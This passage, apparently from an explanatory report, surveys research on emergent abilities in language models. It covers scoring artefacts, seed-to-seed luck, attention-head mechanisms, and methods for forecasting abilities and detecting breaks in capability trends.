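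The error formula leads to the same conclusion. L(c/N)^a is the negative logarithm of the score, which fell from 2.53 to 0.22 as the model grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. An elevenfold drop for a 13-fold increase in size requires an exponent a of about 0.93. Extending this curve down to 6 billion parameters gives a score of 0.6%, which matches the flat part of the published graph. But scaling laws for general text usually have much smaller exponents. With an exponent of 0.05, the score would have risen only from 8% to 11%. So all-or-nothing scoring explains why the small models seemed unable to add, but not why the larger ones improved so much faster than an ordinary scaling law would suggest.

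One can also accept the arithmetic but dispute the word "mirage", because for many purposes only the exact answer is useful. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If an AI agent must get 40 steps right in a row and cannot repair mistakes, raising its reliability per step from 80% to 99% would take it from almost never finishing to finishing two times in three. The customer would experience that as a real leap. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want.

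A sudden jump can be real even if there were earlier signs of it that were hard to read. A finer score, such as reliability per step, could help forecasters predict the jump, but it would have to be accurate. A forecaster who estimates 95% reliability per step would predict that the agent finishes a 40-step task 13% of the time. If the true reliability is 94% or 96%, the agent would finish 8% or 20% of the time, respectively.

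### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

Finer scores don't solve the whole problem, because a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute, first using the probability the model gave the right answer, then again after each step in turning that probability into a mark.

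The first score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next step divides that probability by the total probability of the answer options, so that the options add up to 100%, and this lowered the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

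The trouble comes from the wrong options. If the right option has a 40% share and the three wrong ones have 20% each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has the other 60%, it answers incorrectly. So the mark depends on how probability moves among the wrong options as well as on how much the right one receives. In this invented example, option A is correct:

| | A | B | C | D | A's share | Mark |
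|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger model | 10% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 33% | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option five times as much probability as the smaller one does, but it gets the question wrong. Its Brier score is also worse, at 0.71 against 0.48 (lower is better). Switching from accuracy to the Brier score removed LaMDA's leaps in 2023, but in the 2024 study it did not restore the close relationship with compute. The Brier score is calculated from the same shares, so it can't recover the information lost when the probabilities were divided by their total.

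Shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out over many questions. A shift changes the mark only if one of those options was close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models with more compute tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as to the right one. But for a given probability on the right option, the amount on the wrong ones could differ by orders of magnitude. They proposed forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, and left open whether anyone could do this accurately enough.

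### The same model, trained twice

All these studies treat a model's score as a property of its size and training. But training starts from random values and normally uses the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seed.

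In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into two groups, with few in between. One group had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and scored well, while the other had not and scored badly. As model size increased, more of the models fell into the successful group.

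Whether this looks like a jump depends on how the researcher summarises the runs. In the following invented example, a successful run scores 90% and an unsuccessful one scores zero:

| Size of model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
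| 6 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average score rises gradually, but no individual model is half able to do the task. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4, although there is nothing special about those sizes. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 19% chance of seeing the first success at size 2, 30% at size 3, 27% at size 4 and 15% at size 5. In 44% of such series, at least one model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the researcher might well blame the larger model's design.

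Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models, where the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly. On a counting task, the average fell over some range of sizes because a smaller share of models succeeded, even though the successful models kept improving.

The number of layers also had a real threshold. Single-layer models perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but never learned to add longer ones at any width tested. Among models of a fixed width, the successful group appeared suddenly at three layers, though most three-layer models still failed. A study with one run per size would therefore probably have placed the threshold too high.

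Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing marking had produced the two peaks by rescoring the addition models on the error of the worst token in each answer, a measure that can change only gradually. The two peaks remained, which is much better evidence of a real difference between models than an exact-match score could provide.

The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they approximated this by taking a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and resetting its last layer to random values in 80 different ways. They trained all 80 copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%,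 the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies reached roughly that level. A model three times as large reached it reliably when MMLU made up 10% of the mix.

Scoring the copies by the log probability of the right answer did not remove the split, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). In some settings, this finer score revealed groups that accuracy had hidden. However, the copies started from the same trained model, and what most of them relearned was how to answer a multiple-choice question. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much two complete training runs of a leading model would differ.

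The third experiment is the clearest example of how an average can hide a change in individual models. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. Three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero. If 70 out of 100 six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest zero, their average would also have been 70%, and a graph of averages would have shown no change.

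Developers can't use training error, their usual gauge, to tell a successful run from an unsuccessful one. Its distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, even though the distribution of MMLU results did not.

### Learning which tokens matter

Zhao and colleagues showed that luck matters, but they did not show what the lucky models had acquired. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced the difference to attention heads, of which a language model has many. For each token, a head sets how much weight every earlier token receives, and this determines what information the model can use. In an untrained model, the weights are spread almost evenly. Before the model can perform a task, some heads must learn to put most of their weight on the few tokens relevant to it.

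The researchers used Pythia, a set of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size, each trained with a different random seed. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different times.

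In a single run of 143,000 steps, one 410-million-parameter model gave the right token a probability near zero for most of training. The probability then rose to about 0.6 between two saved copies 1,000 steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues rightly describe this as an abrupt change under a continuous metric. But an earlier rise from 0.001 to 0.02 would not be visible on a graph of probability, so the graph doesn't rule out gradual improvement before the jump.

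Their intervention is more convincing. They inserted the attention weights from the copy that could do the task into the copy from just before, changing nothing else. Transferring the weights of 16 heads recovered most of the gain, so the earlier copy could already do nearly everything else the task required. For the number sequence, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the earlier occurrence and copied what had followed it. The model needed both, which may be one reason partial progress barely showed in its answers.

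The right weights for ordinary text are unknown, so the researchers also built artificial tasks in which they knew which positions mattered. In one, the model had to combine a fixed selection from 16 binary digits to produce each output. Selections of about half the positions were the hardest to learn. One would expect this if training amounts to a search through the possible selections, since there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16 and only 560 ways to choose 3. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right positions, the models learned almost immediately.

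The search may also explain why size helps. Adding heads improved learning on both artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately. A companion article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), compares the heads to lottery tickets. On this account, a larger model is more likely to find the pattern and will probably find it sooner, but the random starting values strongly affect when. The article adds that the model gains the ability when it acquires a definite pattern, not through a coin flip at every step of training.

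All this evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters doing elementary tasks, and the Pythia tests mostly used one prompt per task. Different prompts crossed over at slightly different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise less abruptly. This fits an older idea, which Baherwani and colleagues support, that language models learn a very large number of small skills, each in a short burst. On this view, overall performance looks smooth because the bursts come at different times.

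### Measurement, real change and luck

Measurement probably explains most of the long flat stretch in scores for the cases that Wei and colleagues collected. Smaller models were improving, but all-or-nothing scoring, short tests and gaps between model sizes hid the improvement. Whether anyone can detect it early enough to predict an ability is a separate, practical question.

The real abruptness occurs within individual training runs. A network needs some minimum capacity to learn a given method, and with enough capacity it may learn the method in a small fraction of its training. Neither fact implies that every model gains the ability at the same size, which is what the early graphs seemed to suggest.

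Luck affects which training runs produce an ability and when. A developer usually trains its largest model only once. If 60% of such runs would learn a certain ability, then 60% is the best forecast possible from smaller models, and no one can predict before training begins whether a particular run will learn it. This uncertainty is large for a single dangerous ability but much smaller for a broad index. If a benchmark tested 100 independent abilities, each with a 60% chance, a model would typically learn about 60 of them, give or take 5. Luck could therefore explain why one model unexpectedly gained one skill, but it is a poor explanation for a broad index that rises faster over several successive models.

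## Can an ability be predicted before it shows in test scores?

Small models may be improving at a task even while they all score near zero on it. Forecasting from that improvement requires measuring it and knowing how to extrapolate it. Most methods compare models of different sizes and estimate how capable a model must be before the ability appears. A newer approach is to look inside a single model during training for signs that the ability is developing.

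### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts will score zero on 99% of 100-question tests. A model ten times as good will still score zero on 90% of them, so a tenfold improvement would usually go unnoticed. The remedy is to make many more attempts, since about 30,000 give a 95% chance of seeing the weaker model succeed at least once.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's coding ability by running smaller models repeatedly on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For each model, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate over the problems. It then fitted a power law, −(average log success rate) = αC^(−k), where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions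 before GPT-4's training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, and no other method described here extrapolates nearly as far. But the fit used only problems that every small model had solved at least once, so it could not predict when a wholly absent ability would appear. OpenAI also reported a case where simple extrapolation failed. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

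OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open one called PassUntil. The model attempts each question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. If it needs K attempts to get r successes, its estimated success rate is r/K. The method uses more attempts on harder questions and can detect success rates as low as about 0.001%.

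The researchers then assumed that the success rate follows e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. The same kind of formula reconciles smooth scaling laws with sudden leaps in exact-match scores. Under this assumption, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. They tried fitting one curve to each whole test, and then a separate curve to each question, with help from the model's error on the correct answers:

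| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure is the first prediction in the last column, which missed the true value by only 0.05%. That looks partly lucky, because the same method was 3% too high on HumanEval in the second series. On Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, it was 19% too high. A prediction that is 19% too high is still much more useful than a conventional 100-question test, on which a model with a 0.26% success rate would score zero about three times in four. The bigger limitation is that the extrapolation was short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times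 as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute.

Finer scoring also showed that the formula could not predict some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight that required the model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates accelerated more than the formula allows. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, which left too few data points to tell whether the formula held. The researchers could fit a curve to such tasks afterwards, but they did not claim to predict them.

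It would be natural to blame tasks that take several steps. Hu and colleagues proved that, if each step follows the formula, multi-step tasks should do the opposite: improvement slows as the hardest step comes to dominate. They suggested instead that a model may contain more than one method for a task, and that a better method takes over as the model grows. In this invented example, both methods follow the formula perfectly, and the model uses whichever works better:

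| Relative size | Method A | Method B | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | Under 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.06% | 0.23% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.99% | 63% | 63% |

A forecaster who measured the first two sizes without error would predict 0.5% for the third. If this happens in real models, extra attempts won't fix the forecast, because the small models' successes come from a method that the large model won't use. The evidence for this is thin, since Hu and colleagues used 20 questions per task and described their own test of the idea as superficial.

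Cost is another obstacle. Sampling works well for short answers that a computer can check, but if each attempt at a long task cost a dollar, a question that needed the full 100,000 attempts would cost $100,000.

### Bringing the threshold forward

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing already scores 25% on questions with four options, which hides small improvements. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got around this problem by finetuning finished models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The finetuned models rose above chance at a lower level of general capability than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they were trained on, the earlier this happened.

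The method tracks how the threshold moves with the amount of finetuning data. It measures general capability by the model's loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. Snell and colleagues described the score on a task as A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the loss, E is the threshold, B is the score at chance and A is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below E. They let E depend on D, the number of finetuning examples, as E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted threshold for a model without finetuning.

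For example, suppose α is 1, and the threshold is a loss of 2.1 with 5,000 examples and 2.0 with 500. Each tenfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so with five examples it should be 1.8. The forecaster can then use an ordinary scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach a loss of 1.8.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open language models. They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the more capable of the small models, to find out how early a prediction could succeed:

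| Test | Compute of the first model above chance, relative to the best model needed for a successful prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If a developer's next model uses ten times the compute of its current one, a fourfold lead covers about 60% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and a twofold lead covers about 30%. One GSM8K prediction also failed narrowly, between two that succeeded.

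The researchers also tried APPS, a much harder set of programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. After finetuning the three models on varying amounts of data, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they had no larger Llama 2 model. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, but reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 in loss, which counted as a success in the main tests, could therefore make the size estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

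Nobody fully understands why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further ordinary training would have caused, or it may bring out an ability the model already nearly had. Snell and colleagues suspect that this forecasting method will work less well for AI agents, whose tasks combine many skills. That is a serious limitation because developers now most need to forecast agents' abilities.

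### Borrowing other people's models

Both PassUntil and finetuning require a series of similar models, which few people outside a large laboratory can train. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen, along with their scores on eight common benchmarks.

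Training compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different families, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute. The researchers instead used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of test scores along which models differ most. One combination, close to a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

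To forecast a new ability, they assumed that the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of the three scores. They fitted the weights on 47 weaker models and tested the forecasts on 30 stronger ones. The method predicted the later rise on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It did much better than extrapolating from training compute.

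Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because a researcher can keep adjusting a method until it fits results that are already known.

The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents, using only models that scored much lower. The predictions relied heavily on coding scores. This result is useful for forecasters who want to know whether ordinary tests can predict agent performance, but the predictions were checked against only GPT-4 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other.

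The method cannot determine the right curve when every model scores at chance, which is when forecasters need it most, because many different curves then fit equally well. The weaker models were "only slightly above random" on some tasks, and that slight margin fixes the position of the curve. The method also assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few general abilities. A new training technique that improved performance on long tasks without raising ordinary benchmark scores would break that assumption, though Ruan and colleagues could predict the benefit of known techniques, such as having a model write out its reasoning.

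A forecaster can also look for an easier task that improves earlier. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Zhang and others on these proxy tasks, chosen because small models' results on them correlate with the later ability. The researchers found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not completely unpredictable. The difficulty is choosing the proxy, because a correlation that held for past models may not hold for the next one.

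### When small models mislead

All of these methods depend on small differences between weak models, and some of those differences are noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined when such differences can be trusted. During the last stretch of training, one model's score on ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points across saved copies, so a forecaster who tested a different copy would have drawn a different trend.

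They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, divided by the group's average score. Its noise is how much one model's score varies between its last few saved copies, also divided by the average. If comparable models score between 30% and 40%, and each model's score typically varies by 1 percentage point between copies, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. If they scored between 30% and 32%, the ratio would be 2, and the ranking of any two models could easily be due to chance.

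The researchers took models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked whether small versions ranked in the same order as versions with 1 billion parameters. The small versions' rankings were more reliable on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, with a correlation of 0.79 between the ratio and reliability. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted reliability well. Predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores were also worse on noisier benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.65.

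Some of the random error in test scores is easy to reduce. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging results from several saved copies of a model and by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, even when this removed more than half of the questions. But these fixes can't reveal an ability that small models show no trace of.

Poor tuning can also make small models perform worse than they could. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

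Good settings are rarer for small models. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of getting close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The small model will usually look worse than it should, so the researcher will tend to overestimate how much size helps.

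Extrapolation magnifies any remaining errors. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent sets of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimated floor, the error that remains at any scale, varied so much. They also compared two language model designs. One was better throughout the range they tested, but which one was predicted to be better beyond that range depended on whether they let the two designs have different floors.

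Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about using small experiments to choose between designs, but much less so about predicting abilities. They cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if their training data are the same. Developers usually change their data from one model to the next, so they can't assume that a threshold measured on the old data still applies.

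### Grokking: an ability that forms out of sight

Even a perfect forecast from smaller models would leave some uncertainty, because chance affects which training runs acquire an ability and when. Signs inside the model could reduce this uncertainty because they come from the run being forecast. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, learns the general rule quite suddenly.

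Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained on 30% of all possible sums and tested on the rest. A network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out exactly what the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this for five values of the frequency w and adds the results, which all peak together only at the correct answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but its performance improved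 slightly when they removed the others.

With this knowledge, they could track progress during the long period when test scores barely changed. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the error without those frequencies, and it rises on the training sums as the network relies less on memory. Both changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Test accuracy jumped in this final phase, when the general method was already in place.

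Grokking is therefore a clear example of a hard-to-read signal. The network's weights gave a usable warning that the test score did not, but Nanda and colleagues found their measures by studying the finished network. Someone watching the first such run would not have known which five frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training.

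A general theory can help with this. According to the same review, Varma and others explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network, which differ in how efficiently they use its weights. The theory let them correctly predict new behaviour, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. Predicting new behaviour is a better test of a theory than explaining a known jump, but these predictions still concerned a type of ability that researchers had already seen.

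### The heads that come before copying

Similarly, language models learn to copy from their own context. If a text contains "Marie Dubois" and later "Marie" again, the model learns to predict "Dubois". This requires two attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head, which does the copying. Pythia models needed the same two heads to continue a repeating number sequence. The previous-token head usually forms first, which makes it a possible precursor.

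*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form in a short window of training. The timing didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and the same change appeared in small models trained on different data. The timing is still partly predictable from the set-up. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in a simplified model that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes the wait about four times as long. But such a formula predicts the same time for every run with the same set-up, even if their random starting values differ.

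In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer language models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds, and tried to forecast each run separately. A model counted as able to copy once its error on repeated text fell by at least 2 natural-log units, meaning it gave the right token about seven times as much probability. The forecasting alarm went off when the strength of the previous-token head passed 0.10.

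The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. When the alarm went off earlier, the ability almost always appeared earlier too, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean identical order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear.

A rule based on ordinary training loss ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps. In one case it was 25 steps late, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight. The rule was detecting the jump as it happened, so a high correlation alone doesn't make an indicator useful. Howe conceded that the comparison planned in advance, which looked only at correlation, was the wrong one. The models' early copying behaviour didn't help predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

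Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and the ability appeared inside it in all 15 of the others. The point at which the ability appeared varied by 1,750 steps across runs, so the precursor allowed a window about one-sixth as wide as one covering every past result. The same rule also correctly predicted all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training text, and 9 out of 10 runs in a new artificial language.

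### False alarms and the trap language

An early indicator is of little use if it appears just as often in models that never gain the ability. Most studies of emergence can't measure this because they look only at models that gained it. Howe also trained models that couldn't. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where copying doesn't help with prediction, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off for any of these models.

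That success depended on the language. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in this simple language the head had no use except for copying. So Howe built a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one whether or not the text repeats. In that language, all ten models that could not learn to copy set off the alarm. Because the head forms there with or without the ability, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change a forecast.

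The fix was to require both a strong previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated text at the same time. Neither sign is reliable alone, as the improvement also produced brief false alarms in two runs. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked models. They also put the ten models that did learn to copy in exactly the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. The combination works because each sign rules out a different mistake. The head might be forming for some other purpose, and a slight improvement in copying might be temporary.

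Across all experiments, the repaired alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

The warning of 975 steps did not stay fixed in further tests. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the time to the ability, about 84%, with a range of 74% to 90% over 80 runs. The best guess for the ability's arrival is therefore 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needed a fresh test. In all five runs at a new learning rate, the ability arrived within the predicted limits of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, those limits are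 steps 5,550 and 6,800, a window of 1,250 steps, which is about four times as wide as the original window.

Public models give some evidence that an ability can be predicted before it shows in test scores. In the saved copies of three model families, the previous-token head was always in place before the copying ability. One early copy of OLMo 2 had the head but no copying ability. But these models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because developers release copies only at long intervals and five Pythia models all gained the ability at the same point in training.

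Howe's earlier experiments on grokking give reason for caution about monitors in general. A method tuned to avoid false alarms on ordinary runs gave no warning once Howe changed how the networks were trained. Another appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it mostly detected the experimenter's own intervention. Howe reports these failures in full, which makes the positive results more credible. Still, independent replication would be very valuable, because this is the work of a single author, on one ability, in models small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. Howe also kept the record of advance predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party.

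### What would carry over to the largest models?

In every success so far, the researchers knew which ability they were looking for. They also needed other things that a developer of leading models may not have:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Can it work if every current model scores at chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Answers that a computer can check cheaply | Yes, if some attempts succeed |
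| Finetuning | Training examples of the task | Yes, over short distances |
| Public models | Scores for many comparable models | No, some must be slightly above chance |
| Internal precursor | A known mechanism, and runs with and without the ability | Yes |

A developer worried about a specific ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, can still write a test for it, let its current model make thousands of attempts, and finetune the model on examples. If the model still fails after a serious effort, that is decent evidence that a slightly larger model trained in the same way will fail without finetuning. It is weak evidence about a model with ten times the compute, because the finetuning method's lead was only about twofold in compute on two of its four tests. It is also weak evidence about a model trained on different data.

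Internal precursors are further from practical use. Howe points out that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that laboratories train a leading model only once, so they have no comparable runs for calibrating an alarm. They could train smaller models without the relevant data to measure how often the alarm is false, but only if they knew which data the ability depended on. The warning might also be short. If the 84% proportion held in a 90-day training run, which nobody has tested, the alarm would go off about two weeks before an ability that appeared on the last day.

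A laboratory that doesn't know which ability to look for could monitor thousands of internal features and treat any sudden change as a warning. The main problem would be false alarms. Suppose the laboratory tracks 1,000 features, 10 of which precede a new ability, and its alarm goes off for all 10 and for 5% of the rest. About 50 of the 60 or so alarms would be false. An alarm would raise the chance that a feature precedes a new ability from 1% to about 17%, but the laboratory would still have to work out what each of the 60 features does before it knew which ability to test for.

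## How is a break in a capability trend detected?

Outsiders can rarely examine a model during training, so most of them watch the trend in published scores for a change of slope. They can see the change only after it has begun, but it is still a useful early indicator, because a forecaster who spots it soon enough can expect the next few models to score above the old trend.

### One line or two

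The usual test compares two models of the same scores. In the first, the rate of progress is constant, so y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is the date, and a and b are fitted constants. The second lets the rate change at a date τ, so y = a + bt + d·max(t − τ, 0). The last term is zero until τ and then grows by d points a year, which changes the rate from b to b + d. The slope ratio, (b + d)/b, is the rate after the break divided by the rate before it.

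The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting d to zero makes them identical. Analysts therefore compare the two using a formula that penalizes extra constants, and they prefer the line with the lower value. One common formula, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where n is the number of scores, k is the number of fitted constants and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln(n), which is a larger penalty when there are eight or more scores.

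The penalty is too small if the analyst found τ by trying every possible date, since random scatter will probably look like a bend at one of them. To correct for this, the analyst generates thousands of series from a straight line with realistic scatter, finds the best break in each, and counts how often the fit improves by at least as much as it did in the real series. An analyst who chose the date in advance, for example because a new training method came out then, does not need this correction.

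### The 2024 break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this method to the ECI. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but the test uses only the 17 that set a new record. A computer tried 5,000 break dates, and 8 April 2024 fitted best:

| | One line | Two segments |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted constants | 2 | 4 |
| Points a year | 10.9 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
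| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The slope ratio is 1.85. Epoch AI converts the gap in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a break from 50% to 85%. To check whether the result depended on a few models, the researchers resampled the 17 scores 2,000 times. Two segments scored better than one line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. When they resampled the whole dataset, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence on when it did or by how much.

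Counting the break date as one extra parameter only partly corrects for having searched for it, and resampling doesn't help, because most samples contain whatever bend the original data had. Adding the second segment reduced the squared error by 42%. If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, scatter around a straight trend would have produced an improvement that large about 0.7% of the time. Accounting for the search raises this to roughly 4%, using a standard approximation that assumes evenly spaced scores and independent errors. This is still decent evidence of a break, but much weaker than if the date had been fixed in advance.

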